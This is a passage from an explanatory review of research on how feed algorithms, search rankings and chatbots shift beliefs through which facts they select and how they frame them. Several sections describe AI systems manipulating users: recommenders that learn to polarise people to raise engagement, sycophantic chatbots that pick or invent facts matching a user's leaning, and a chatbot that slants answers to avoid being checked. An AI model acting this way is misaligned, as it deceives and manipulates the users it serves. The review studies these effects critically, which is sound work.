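Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. People who switched it on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index, which guards against singling out a few chance results. The index rose by 0.12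 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone at the median past about 5% of the population.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same three measures changed by about one point or less, and the index changed by 0.02 standard deviations. None of these changes was statistically significant. This comparison included three times as many people as the other one, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

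Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common on the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common, while liberal posts were 3% more common.

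The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. As a result, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the null result for switching off, because users who turn the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts they found through it and followed.

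This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who switched it off had already been using it before the experiment. The minority who had actively chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated, and read more hard news on X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but it cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as how much a person dislikes having software choose for them. New follows may also explain only part of the persistence. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch it on.

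Some participants ignored their assignment or left the study. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension recorded 89% compliance among the people who ran it. Because compliance was imperfect, the estimates slightly understate the effect of actually using the other feed. People who had to change feeds dropped out a little more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that recalculates an effect under the most unfavourable assumptions about who left, and concluded that this difference could not have produced the result.

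Science Media Centre Spain consulted four outside experts for *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All four considered the study rigorous, but they disagreed somewhat about what it means. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thinks the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in that place and year happened to be conservative. On this view, the same software could move opinion to the left in another country. Belén Laspra, a philosopher, stressed that the algorithm shifted particular attitudes without converting anyone to another party. Celia Díaz Catalán noted that the participants were already frequent users and that X changes its algorithm constantly, so the results might be different today.

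The political lean predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, cites a 2022 study of Twitter in which the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. In the 2023 experiment, the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to establish this difference firmly.

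Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the posts were accurate, so false posts may have caused some of the shift. Ranking false posts is still selection, but we can't infer from the experiment how far a feed of true posts would have moved people.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. They published the results in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Yet their political attitudes, polarisation and political knowledge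 did not detectably change.

In related experiments from the same collaboration, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts, and users saw less political news, but their opinions stayed the same.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running, that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a temporarily modified algorithmic one, and the difference might have been larger with the usual algorithm.

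### Moving hostile posts up or down

Swapping one feed for another changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of one kind of post within X's algorithmic feed. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model for scoring. The model checked for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust. If a political post showed at least four of them, the extension could move it. Feeds stayed unaltered for the first three days. The extension then pushed such posts far down one group's feeds for a week and inserted extra ones into another group's. Each group had its own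 control group. The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people finished it.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the rise in affective polarisation in the United States. Both changes are still small on a 100-degree scale, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. The two effects are also oddly similar in size, given that the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the second saw only 23% more. With intervals this wide, chance may explain the similarity.

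Short surveys inside the feed also measured changes in anger of about 5 points on a 100-point scale, in the expected directions. These changes had disappeared by the final survey, so the change in warmth may not last long either.

The experiment is good evidence about selection because the control groups allow a fairly clean comparison. The extension did not change the wording of the posts, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team did not remove anything. Participants in the group that saw fewer hostile posts could still find those posts if they scrolled far enough.

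### Why the experiments can all be right

The Meta experiment and half of the X experiment had the same result. Both switched off the algorithm for people who were used to an algorithmic feed, and in both, political attitudes did not change. The difference comes from the other half of the X experiment, which switched the algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it. The Meta study did not test this. If an algorithm has most of its influence early, by introducing users to accounts that they go on to follow, then switching it off later is a poor test of that influence.

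It is harder to explain why switching on X's algorithm did not change affective polarisation when moving hostile posts changed it within a week. One reason may be that the X experiment changed the whole mix of posts. The algorithmic feed had more posts from activists but also more entertainment, and some of the effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues isolated the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, and for one group they removed nearly all of them from view. They also asked about feelings the day after the experiment ended, during an election campaign. Feelings about parties may also be harder to change than opinions about current events, since someone who has disliked Republicans for twenty years may have no firm view of Zelensky.

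Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 may also be different. X has more political content, and its owner has his own preferences. Audits can show whether other platforms' feeds favor one political side. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 323 experiments using automated accounts. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so an audit can't show whether a skewed feed affects what people think.

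### Search rankings and narrow queries

Search engines give users more control than feeds do, because users choose the search terms, but they still tend to read the first results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested how much this matters in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates and said whom they preferred, then briefly used a mock search engine and gave their preferences again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring the rival first.

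The rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and many participants showed no awareness of the bias. The 20% is relative to the number who already supported the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 people supported her beforehand, a 20% increase means 60 did afterwards, a change of ten percentage points.

This is a large effect, but the conditions favoured it. In the American experiments, the candidates were from an Australian election that few participants knew anything about. The researchers also made the results as one-sided as possible and asked about preferences immediately. The Indian experiment avoided the first problem by using real voters during a real election, but it did not avoid the other two. The experiments are also not evidence that any search engine has ranked candidates this way. According to Gauthier and colleagues, studies of Google have found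 little evidence that it puts users in filter bubbles, where personalised results mostly match what each person already thinks.

However, users can produce one-sided results without personalisation. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, then wrote a search query to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the queries were one-sided, such as "caffeine health risks". They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% of them said they were trying to confirm their beliefs.

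Leung and Urminsky then assigned queries at random, so one person might search Google for "nuclear energy is good" and another for "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards leaned in the direction of the query they had received. To check whether the wording of the query alone had influenced them, the researchers showed other participants identical results about caffeine under three different queries. These participants' beliefs did not differ by query, so the search results were responsible. ChatGPT produced similar differences, even though its answers mentioned the other side.

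Narrow searches can also affect behaviour. In a laboratory study, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Most people's queries are not one-sided, so the everyday effect is smaller than in these experiments, which tested one-sided queries. In one study, 751 people searched for information about caffeine using either their own words or the broad query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 for the broad query. The direction of the query accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64. Beliefs therefore persisted mostly for other reasons. People may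 have had good grounds for them or little interest in caffeine.

The researchers also built their own search engine to see whether broader results would change more minds. In one test, it alternated results for the user's own query with results for caffeine's risks and benefits. People who saw this mixture ended up with a more favourable view of caffeine than those who saw only results for their own query (4.72 against 4.22). Broader results also changed people's views in a similar test on whether thinking abilities decline with age. Users in both tests found the broader results no less useful or relevant, though a search company might expect such results to annoy its customers.

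But a belief that changes more does not necessarily become more accurate. Equal space for risks and benefits has the same drawback as the equal-time baseline for news about the flu shot. Caffeine is a convenient topic for these experiments because the arguments on both sides have some merit. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung said the team needs to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate material.

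### Recommenders that gain by changing what users like

X's feed formula takes a user's tastes as given and selects posts to match them. But a recommender whose reward covers several months also has an incentive to change those tastes.

Suppose a feed shows a user one post a day for 100 days, and she clicks on 10% of calm posts and 8% of angry ones. Software that considers only the next click will show her calm posts every day, for an expected total of 10 clicks. But suppose ten days of angry posts would raise her click rate on them to 20% from then on. Showing only angry posts would then produce an expected 18.8 clicks, with 0.8 in the first ten days and 18 in the remaining 90. Software that learns to maximise total clicks will therefore show her angry posts from the start, even though nobody has told it to make her angry.

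Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this user tampering. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they use causal diagrams to argue that the incentive is built into systems that optimise long-run engagement when recommendations can change users' preferences. They also simulated a recommender of political posts using Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices lead to the most reward over time. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because partisan posts would then satisfy them more reliably.

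The result depends on the simulated users, who become polarised because the researchers programmed them to. If real people got bored or closed the app, the strategy might not work. Micah Carroll and colleagues address part of this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a model on records of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They judge which changes are suspicious by comparing them with a baseline, such as how preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. In their tests, which also used simulated users, a system that maximised long-run engagement again shifted preferences.

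Some deployed systems have objectives that could lead them to shift users' preferences. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google, describes a YouTube recommender that uses reinforcement learning to take account of rewards beyond the next click. This creates an incentive to shift preferences where doing so increases the reward, but it doesn't show that the system has learned to do so. X's published formula gives less reason for concern, because the model X describes predicts engagement with each post, and the weighted sum has no term for what the user will like in the future. Engineers could still introduce such an incentive indirectly by adjusting the weights to keep people coming back.

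The X experiment shows that a deployed feed can change whom people follow and what they think, and that it raises engagement. User tampering could produce these results, but so could software that simply showed people engaging posts and changed some of their minds as a side effect. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to train one version of a recommender on immediate clicks and another on long-run engagement, give them to similar users, and see whether the second shifted preferences more in directions that increase clicks. Neither the Meta experiments nor the experiments on X made that comparison, and outsiders would find it hard to make without a platform's help.

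## Selection of true facts in conversation

A chatbot chooses which facts to tell a user, and she can't easily notice what it left out because she never sees the facts it chose from. Economists studied this kind of choice before chatbots were common. Their best-known example shows that selective information can sway even someone who knows exactly how it is selected.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

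In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He can't lie, and he must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

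If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she thinks each defendant it incriminates is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 defendants in total, knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

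The judge's reasoning is sound. In 60% of cases she puts the probability of guilt at 50%, and in the other 40% she puts it at zero, which averages out to the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian updating limits a persuader only by requiring that the beliefs he produces average out to the original belief. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once her estimate reaches 50%. Lowering it from 30% to zero does not hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway. The evidence does not make the judge more accurate, because she decides 70 of every 100 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing it.

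Unlike the prosecutor, a factually sycophantic chatbot has the facts before it chooses which one to pass on. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and sees the result whatever it is, but the user may not know that the chatbot is selecting facts. If she doesn't, the chatbot can shift her beliefs on average as well as her decisions.

### Misleading a user with facts alone

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a user starts out undecided between two hypotheses, such as that the flu shot is safe or that it is dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

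1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she thinks danger is 70% likely, she voices worry 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts at random from the world.
3. It reports one of them. A sycophantic chatbot picks the one that will do most for the opinion she has just voiced, while an impartial one picks at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, taking the fact for a random one.

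The researchers vary the sycophancy rate, the share of rounds in which the chatbot picks the flattering fact instead of a random one. Some definitions of sycophancy include this kind of omission. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts a chatbot as endorsing a user's view if, among other things, it omits a relevant caveat because raising it would be uncomfortable.

In the flu-shot example, a fully sycophantic chatbot gives a user who says she is worried an alarming fact 64% of the time, although the shot is safe and only 40% of the facts are alarming. If she says she trusts the shot, she gets an alarming fact only 16% of the time, because both of the facts it can choose from have to be alarming. An undecided user expresses each opinion equally often, so at first she hears alarming facts 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial chatbot.

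The bias appears once she starts to favour one side. If her confidence that the shot is dangerous rises above about 71%, more than half of the facts she hears will be alarming, and her confidence will tend to keep rising. Below that point, it tends to fall back towards the truth. Each alarming fact multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, so a surplus of three alarming facts over reassuring ones raises an undecided user's confidence to 77%, past the tipping point, and a surplus of twelve raises it above 99%.

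The first few rounds therefore matter a lot. Under these rules, about 15% of undecided users will become 99% sure that the safe vaccine is dangerous before they become 99% sure that it is safe. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% will. For users who start out 77% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, the figures are about 57% and 3%.

A sycophantic chatbot does more damage if it can also invent facts. It can then agree with the user every time, so the truth has no effect on what she hears, and half of all undecided users will end up sure of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces the damage, because it can't always find an alarming one, but doesn't eliminate it. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, truthful sycophancy significantly increased the rate of delusional spirals even when the chatbot was sycophantic in just one round out of ten.

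### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic but not how sycophantic hers is. She first treats every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each answer, she revises both her estimate of the rate and her belief about the vaccine. Combining the two kinds of user with the two kinds of chatbot gives four conditions.

| | Unwarned user | Warned user |
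|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Most spirals | Far fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50%. The number declines from 60% upwards |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than with invented facts, but a significant increase even at a rate of 10% | Fewer spirals than for an unwarned user, but a significant increase from a rate of 20%, and more spirals than with invented facts |

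The warning helps in both rows, but it helps more against invented facts. When a chatbot invents support for whatever the user says, a warned user soon concludes that it is unreliable, stops learning from it and stays close to 50%. A very sycophantic chatbot of this kind therefore does her less harm than a moderately sycophantic one.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect than falsehoods because they leave fainter statistical traces. The flu-shot numbers support this. A worried user hears alarming facts 64% of the time if the shot is safe and the chatbot is fully sycophantic, and 60% of the time if the shot is dangerous and the chatbot is impartial. She would need to hear hundreds of facts to tell these situations apart.

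The simulated user could tell the sycophant from the impartial chatbot much faster by claiming to trust the shot. The sycophant would then give her alarming facts only 16% of the time, whereas the impartial chatbot would give them 60% of the time if the shot were dangerous. But she says what she believes, so she runs this test less often as she becomes more worried. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) suggests something similar for real users, who can start several separate conversations from a position of doubt, lean slightly differently in each, and check whether the evidence they get shifts to match.

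A more precise warning would also help, since a user who knew the chatbot's exact rule could correct for it and would eventually reach the truth. The judge also knows the exact rule in her case and still convicts too many people, but she hears only one result per defendant, while the chatbot's user can keep collecting facts about the same vaccine for months.

Chandra and colleagues point out that even a slight rise in the rate of spirals could affect many people when a billion use the product. But multiplying their simulated rates by the number of ChatGPT users doesn't give the number of victims, because the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot.

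### Adding other sources

In this model, a little outside information can slow or reverse the chatbot's effect. With the chatbot alone, a user who voices worry every day needs about 43 days to build up the surplus of twelve. If she also reads one randomly selected news item about the shot each day, it takes about 150 days. With two random items a day, she drifts towards the truth instead.

However, the outside items have to be random. Someone who searches for "flu shot dangers", or whose feed shows her more stories about vaccine injuries because she lingers on them, gets another one-sided sample. Two such sources could shift her beliefs faster than one, especially if she takes their agreement as independent confirmation.

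Allowing only two hypotheses also makes the simulated user easier to mislead. A real person may believe that the shot is safe for almost everyone and causes a severe reaction in a very few. She would expect to come across a news story about one such child now and then, so it should barely change her mind. The model also assumes an endless supply of fresh facts. A chatbot that sticks to the truth about flu shots will sooner or later repeat itself, and a careful listener will not count the same allergic reaction twice. (She might if the chatbot described it differently each time.)

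Ghosh and colleagues include outside evidence in their own model, which treats belief as a quantity that changes continuously. They measure it by *H*, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the false view, so zero means undecided. Without outside evidence, and for a user with no natural leaning either way, it changes at the rate

*aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her fondness for flattery. The second term pulls her back towards indecision, and *r* determines how strongly. (The function sinh grows roughly in proportion to *H* when *H* is small and much faster when it is large.)

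If *a* is less than 2*r*, the pull returns the user to being undecided. Above that threshold, even the slightest leaning grows until she settles on one side. When *a* is twice the threshold, she settles at about 90% confidence. This model also has a tipping point, but it depends on the user's liking for flattery, which the user in the model by Chandra and colleagues doesn't have.

Ghosh and colleagues represent a factual sycophant as a chatbot whose sources lean further towards the user's view the more she believes it. This adds to the feedback in the model, so someone completely indifferent to flattery can still get stuck in a false belief if she gives enough weight to the sources the chatbot cites. Requiring the chatbot to use trusted sources works well against fabrication in this model but less well against cherry-picking. Strong, genuine evidence from outside can reverse the user's belief.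 But the parameters are illustrative, and Ghosh and colleagues did not fit them to real conversations, so the model can't be used to estimate how strong that evidence would have to be.

### Checking only the surprises

Users can also check what a chatbot tells them, but this may backfire if they check only the answers that surprise them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company whose chatbot is less reliable on some topic than its advertising suggests. The user can't tell how reliable it is on that topic, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. The company gains nothing directly when the chatbot agrees with the user.

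A reliable adviser puts more weight on its own evidence and less on what everyone already thought, so its answers are further from what users expect. Suppose the evidence points to a figure 10 units above the one the user expects. An adviser that gives its evidence a weight of 0.8 will answer 8 units above, and one that gives it 0.5 will answer 5 units above. The second adviser can pass for the first by exaggerating. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggerating is the adviser's best policy if users check all answers equally often, even if they check every one.

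The result can reverse when users check surprising answers more often. Any check is bad for the weaker adviser, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. With the weights in this example, a check on an honest answer typically cuts the odds that the adviser is as good as advertised by about a quarter. The company can avoid some of these checks by moving answers closer to what the user expects. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some answers.

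By this logic, a worried user who looks up only reassuring claims about the flu shot gives the company a reason to supply fewer of them. The parallel is loose because the chatbot in this model reports a single estimate and does not choose among facts. Cheng and Reshidi also take the user's checking habits as given and offer no data on how people check. Still, their result suggests that it matters which answers people check, as well as how many.

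### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths analyse a different kind of sycophant. Their user has an initial belief *p(h)* in each of several hypotheses *h*. She picks one with probability *p(h)* and tells the chatbot which. An impartial chatbot would ignore her choice and give her data from the real world, and with enough data she would favour the hypothesis that best predicts what happens. The sycophant instead gives her data that would be typical if her hypothesis were true.

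The user takes the data for real evidence and applies Bayes' rule. After seeing data *d*, her belief in *h* becomes

*p(d|h)* × *p(h)* / *p(d)*

where *p(d|h)* is the chance of seeing *d* if *h* is true and *p(d)* is the overall chance she gave to seeing *d*. To find her average belief afterwards, multiply this by the chance that the chatbot shows her *d*, and add up the results for all possible data. But the chatbot draws its data from her own hypotheses, in proportion to how strongly she believes them, so the chance that it shows her *d* is also *p(d)*. The two cancel, which leaves

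sum over all *d* of *p(d|h)* × *p(h)* = *p(h)*

because the chances of all possible data under any one hypothesis add up to 1. On average, her belief in every hypothesis is exactly what it was before.

The judge's average belief also ended where it began, but that average covered both guilty and innocent defendants. Here the vaccine is safe in every conversation, so real evidence would raise users' average belief that it is safe. An unchanged average means that users as a group have learned nothing.

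Individuals still become more certain. Suppose 1,000 people are undecided, and half tell the chatbot that the flu shot is dangerous while the other half say it is safe. In the first group, 60% of the items each person sees are alarming, compared with 40% in the second. If they all stick to what they said for 100 items, a typical person will see 20 more items that support her stated view than oppose it, enough to make her believe it at odds of more than 3,000 to 1. The average belief is still 50%, but almost everyone is now nearly certain, and half of them are wrong.

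That is much worse than the 15% who go wrong with a factual sycophant. The difference is that a factual sycophant has to start from two real facts, whereas this chatbot can always produce what the hypothesis predicts, usually by making something up. But for some questions true examples are always available, and Batista and Griffiths used one of these questions in their experiment.

### The hidden rule

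The number-sequence experiment adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. All 557 participants started from 2, 4, 6. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. Anyone who made that guess could see 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and feel more confident each time without getting closer to the answer.

Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned participants to five versions of a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One gave them sequences that fitted both their guess and the true rule. Another gave sequences that fitted the true rule but broke their guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third ignored the guess and took even-number sequences from the researchers' random list. The default and agreeable versions had no instructions about which sequences to choose, but the agreeable one was told to praise the participant's thinking.

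| Sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the default chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the wrong answer at the end. Users of the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Users of the agreeable chatbot found the rule 11.8% of the time, twice the default rate, so praise doesn't seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result, although other researchers have separated one-sided facts from praise more directly.

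One of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions was that people would find the rule less often with sequences that fitted their guess than with sequences that broke it. The rates differed in that direction (8.4% against 14.1%), but not significantly (p = 0.143). People using the default chatbot found the rule significantly less often than those given guess-breaking sequences, but only on a one-sided test, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. The large gap between the default chatbot and random sequences has much stronger statistical support (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance.

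Oddly, random sequences worked twice as well as sequences designed to break the guess. The designed sequences may have ruled out too few guesses. The sequence 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two", but it still rises in equal steps, so a participant can move to another guess that is too narrow. A sequence such as 40, 6, 18 rules out all of these guesses at once. If this is right, a chatbot that argues against whatever the user has just said may teach her less than one that ignores it.

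Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the one instructed to confirm. Their test of this was lenient because it treated differences in discovery rate of up to 11.9 percentage points as negligible, twice the default group's entire discovery rate. The two groups' changes in confidence were also similar, but the tests can't rule out a moderate difference there either.

The higher dropout in the random group probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if everyone who left that group had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would still be about 25%. A bigger limitation is that the puzzle took about five minutes and participants had no stake in "goes up by two". Someone who has distrusted vaccines for years might be much harder to influence in either direction.

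### Advice that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) challenges both papers most directly. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and how much to pay for coffee. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice, either after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes or, in the control condition, straight away. If sycophantic advice entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart.

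The chatbot was sycophantic in its choice of arguments. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised did so. The chatbot used two OpenAI models, but the researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones on average.

Yet the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size in the control condition. It shrank at least marginally significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew in only one, the price of coffee. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot also made smaller errors. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% expected the gap to grow, but the survey had first drawn their attention to sycophancy.

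A second version of the chatbot had instructions to make users feel confident in their leaning. In this version, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning, and the gap ended up about the same as with no chatbot. So one-sidedness pushed people apart, but even at this level it only cancelled the benefit of the information. The share of supporting points predicted the size of the gap better than flattery did.

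The 62% is close to the 64% of alarming facts that a factual sycophant shows a worried user. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, someone who took those facts at face value would become more worried. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that real users don't take them at face value. In their own model, the chatbot has some information about the best choice and shifts its advice towards the user's leaning by a certain amount, the slant. The user subtracts the slant she expects and gives what remains a weight *w*. The gap between two users with opposite leanings then changes by

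*w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

For example, one person might be inclined to spend $60 and another $40, with a weight of 0.5. If the slant is $5 and both expect it, the gap between them shrinks from $20 to $10, as it would with any slant they correctly expected. If they expect no slant, the gap shrinks only to $15. It grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than $10, half the initial gap.

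Even naive users can converge in this model, because advice to spend $55 leads someone who was going to spend $60 to spend less. An alarming fact about the flu shot, by contrast, makes a worried user more suspicious however worried she already is. Which model fits better may depend on whether people ask a chatbot how much to do or whether something is true.

There is some evidence that users learn to allow for slant. People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't measure how much slant participants expected.

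The study also could not show a spiral, because each participant discussed each decision only once. The average conversation had about nine messages, half of them from the chatbot. Even if every chatbot message had contained an alarming fact, there would have been too few to reach the surplus of twelve that takes an undecided user past 99%. In reported cases of delusional spirals, people often talked to a chatbot for weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

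## Framing through wording, emphasis and suggested text

A chatbot that passes on every relevant fact can still influence a user through how it presents them. It can describe the same fact in different ways, which researchers call equivalence framing. For example, a surgeon might cite a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. A chatbot can also emphasize some true aspects of a subject over others, which is called emphasis framing. One article about the flu shot might open with the hospital stays it prevents and another with the sore arms it causes, even if each article covers both.

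### The same fact in two wordings

The best-known evidence for equivalence framing comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

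| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 people | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, and the two gambles are also identical. Yet the share of people who chose the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the problem described the outcomes as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses. Some critics reply that ordinary readers may not treat the wordings as equivalent, since "saves 200 people" can mean that at least 200 are saved.

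A Bayesian reasoner would ignore a change of wording only if it carried no information, and wording often carries some. If a surgeon who usually quotes survival rates brings up the death rate, her patient may reasonably suspect that she is worried about this operation. The same inference can mislead a chatbot user if the chatbot mentions deaths only because the user did.

### Where emphasis becomes selection

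With framing, unlike selection, the reader can still find the fact or work it out. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive can get the death rate by subtraction, but an article that mentions only sore arms gives readers no way to work out how many hospital stays the vaccine prevents. If the editor kept even one sentence about those hospital stays, that would be framing rather than selection, because anyone who read to the end would find the fact.

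AI summaries are close to this line because they have to leave out most of what they summarise. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a default, liberal or conservative version. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

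Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of the default AI summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones. All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant but small, at 0.14, 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations respectively. The default summaries would move a person in the middle of the range past about 6% of the population.

The default result matters most for everyday use, because nobody had asked the model for a slant, but it is also the least certain. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Wikipedia was only a convenient baseline, so the experiment can't show which source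 was closer to neutral.

Search engines now put AI summaries above or among their results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had a summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. The table gives the effect of each summary in standard deviations.

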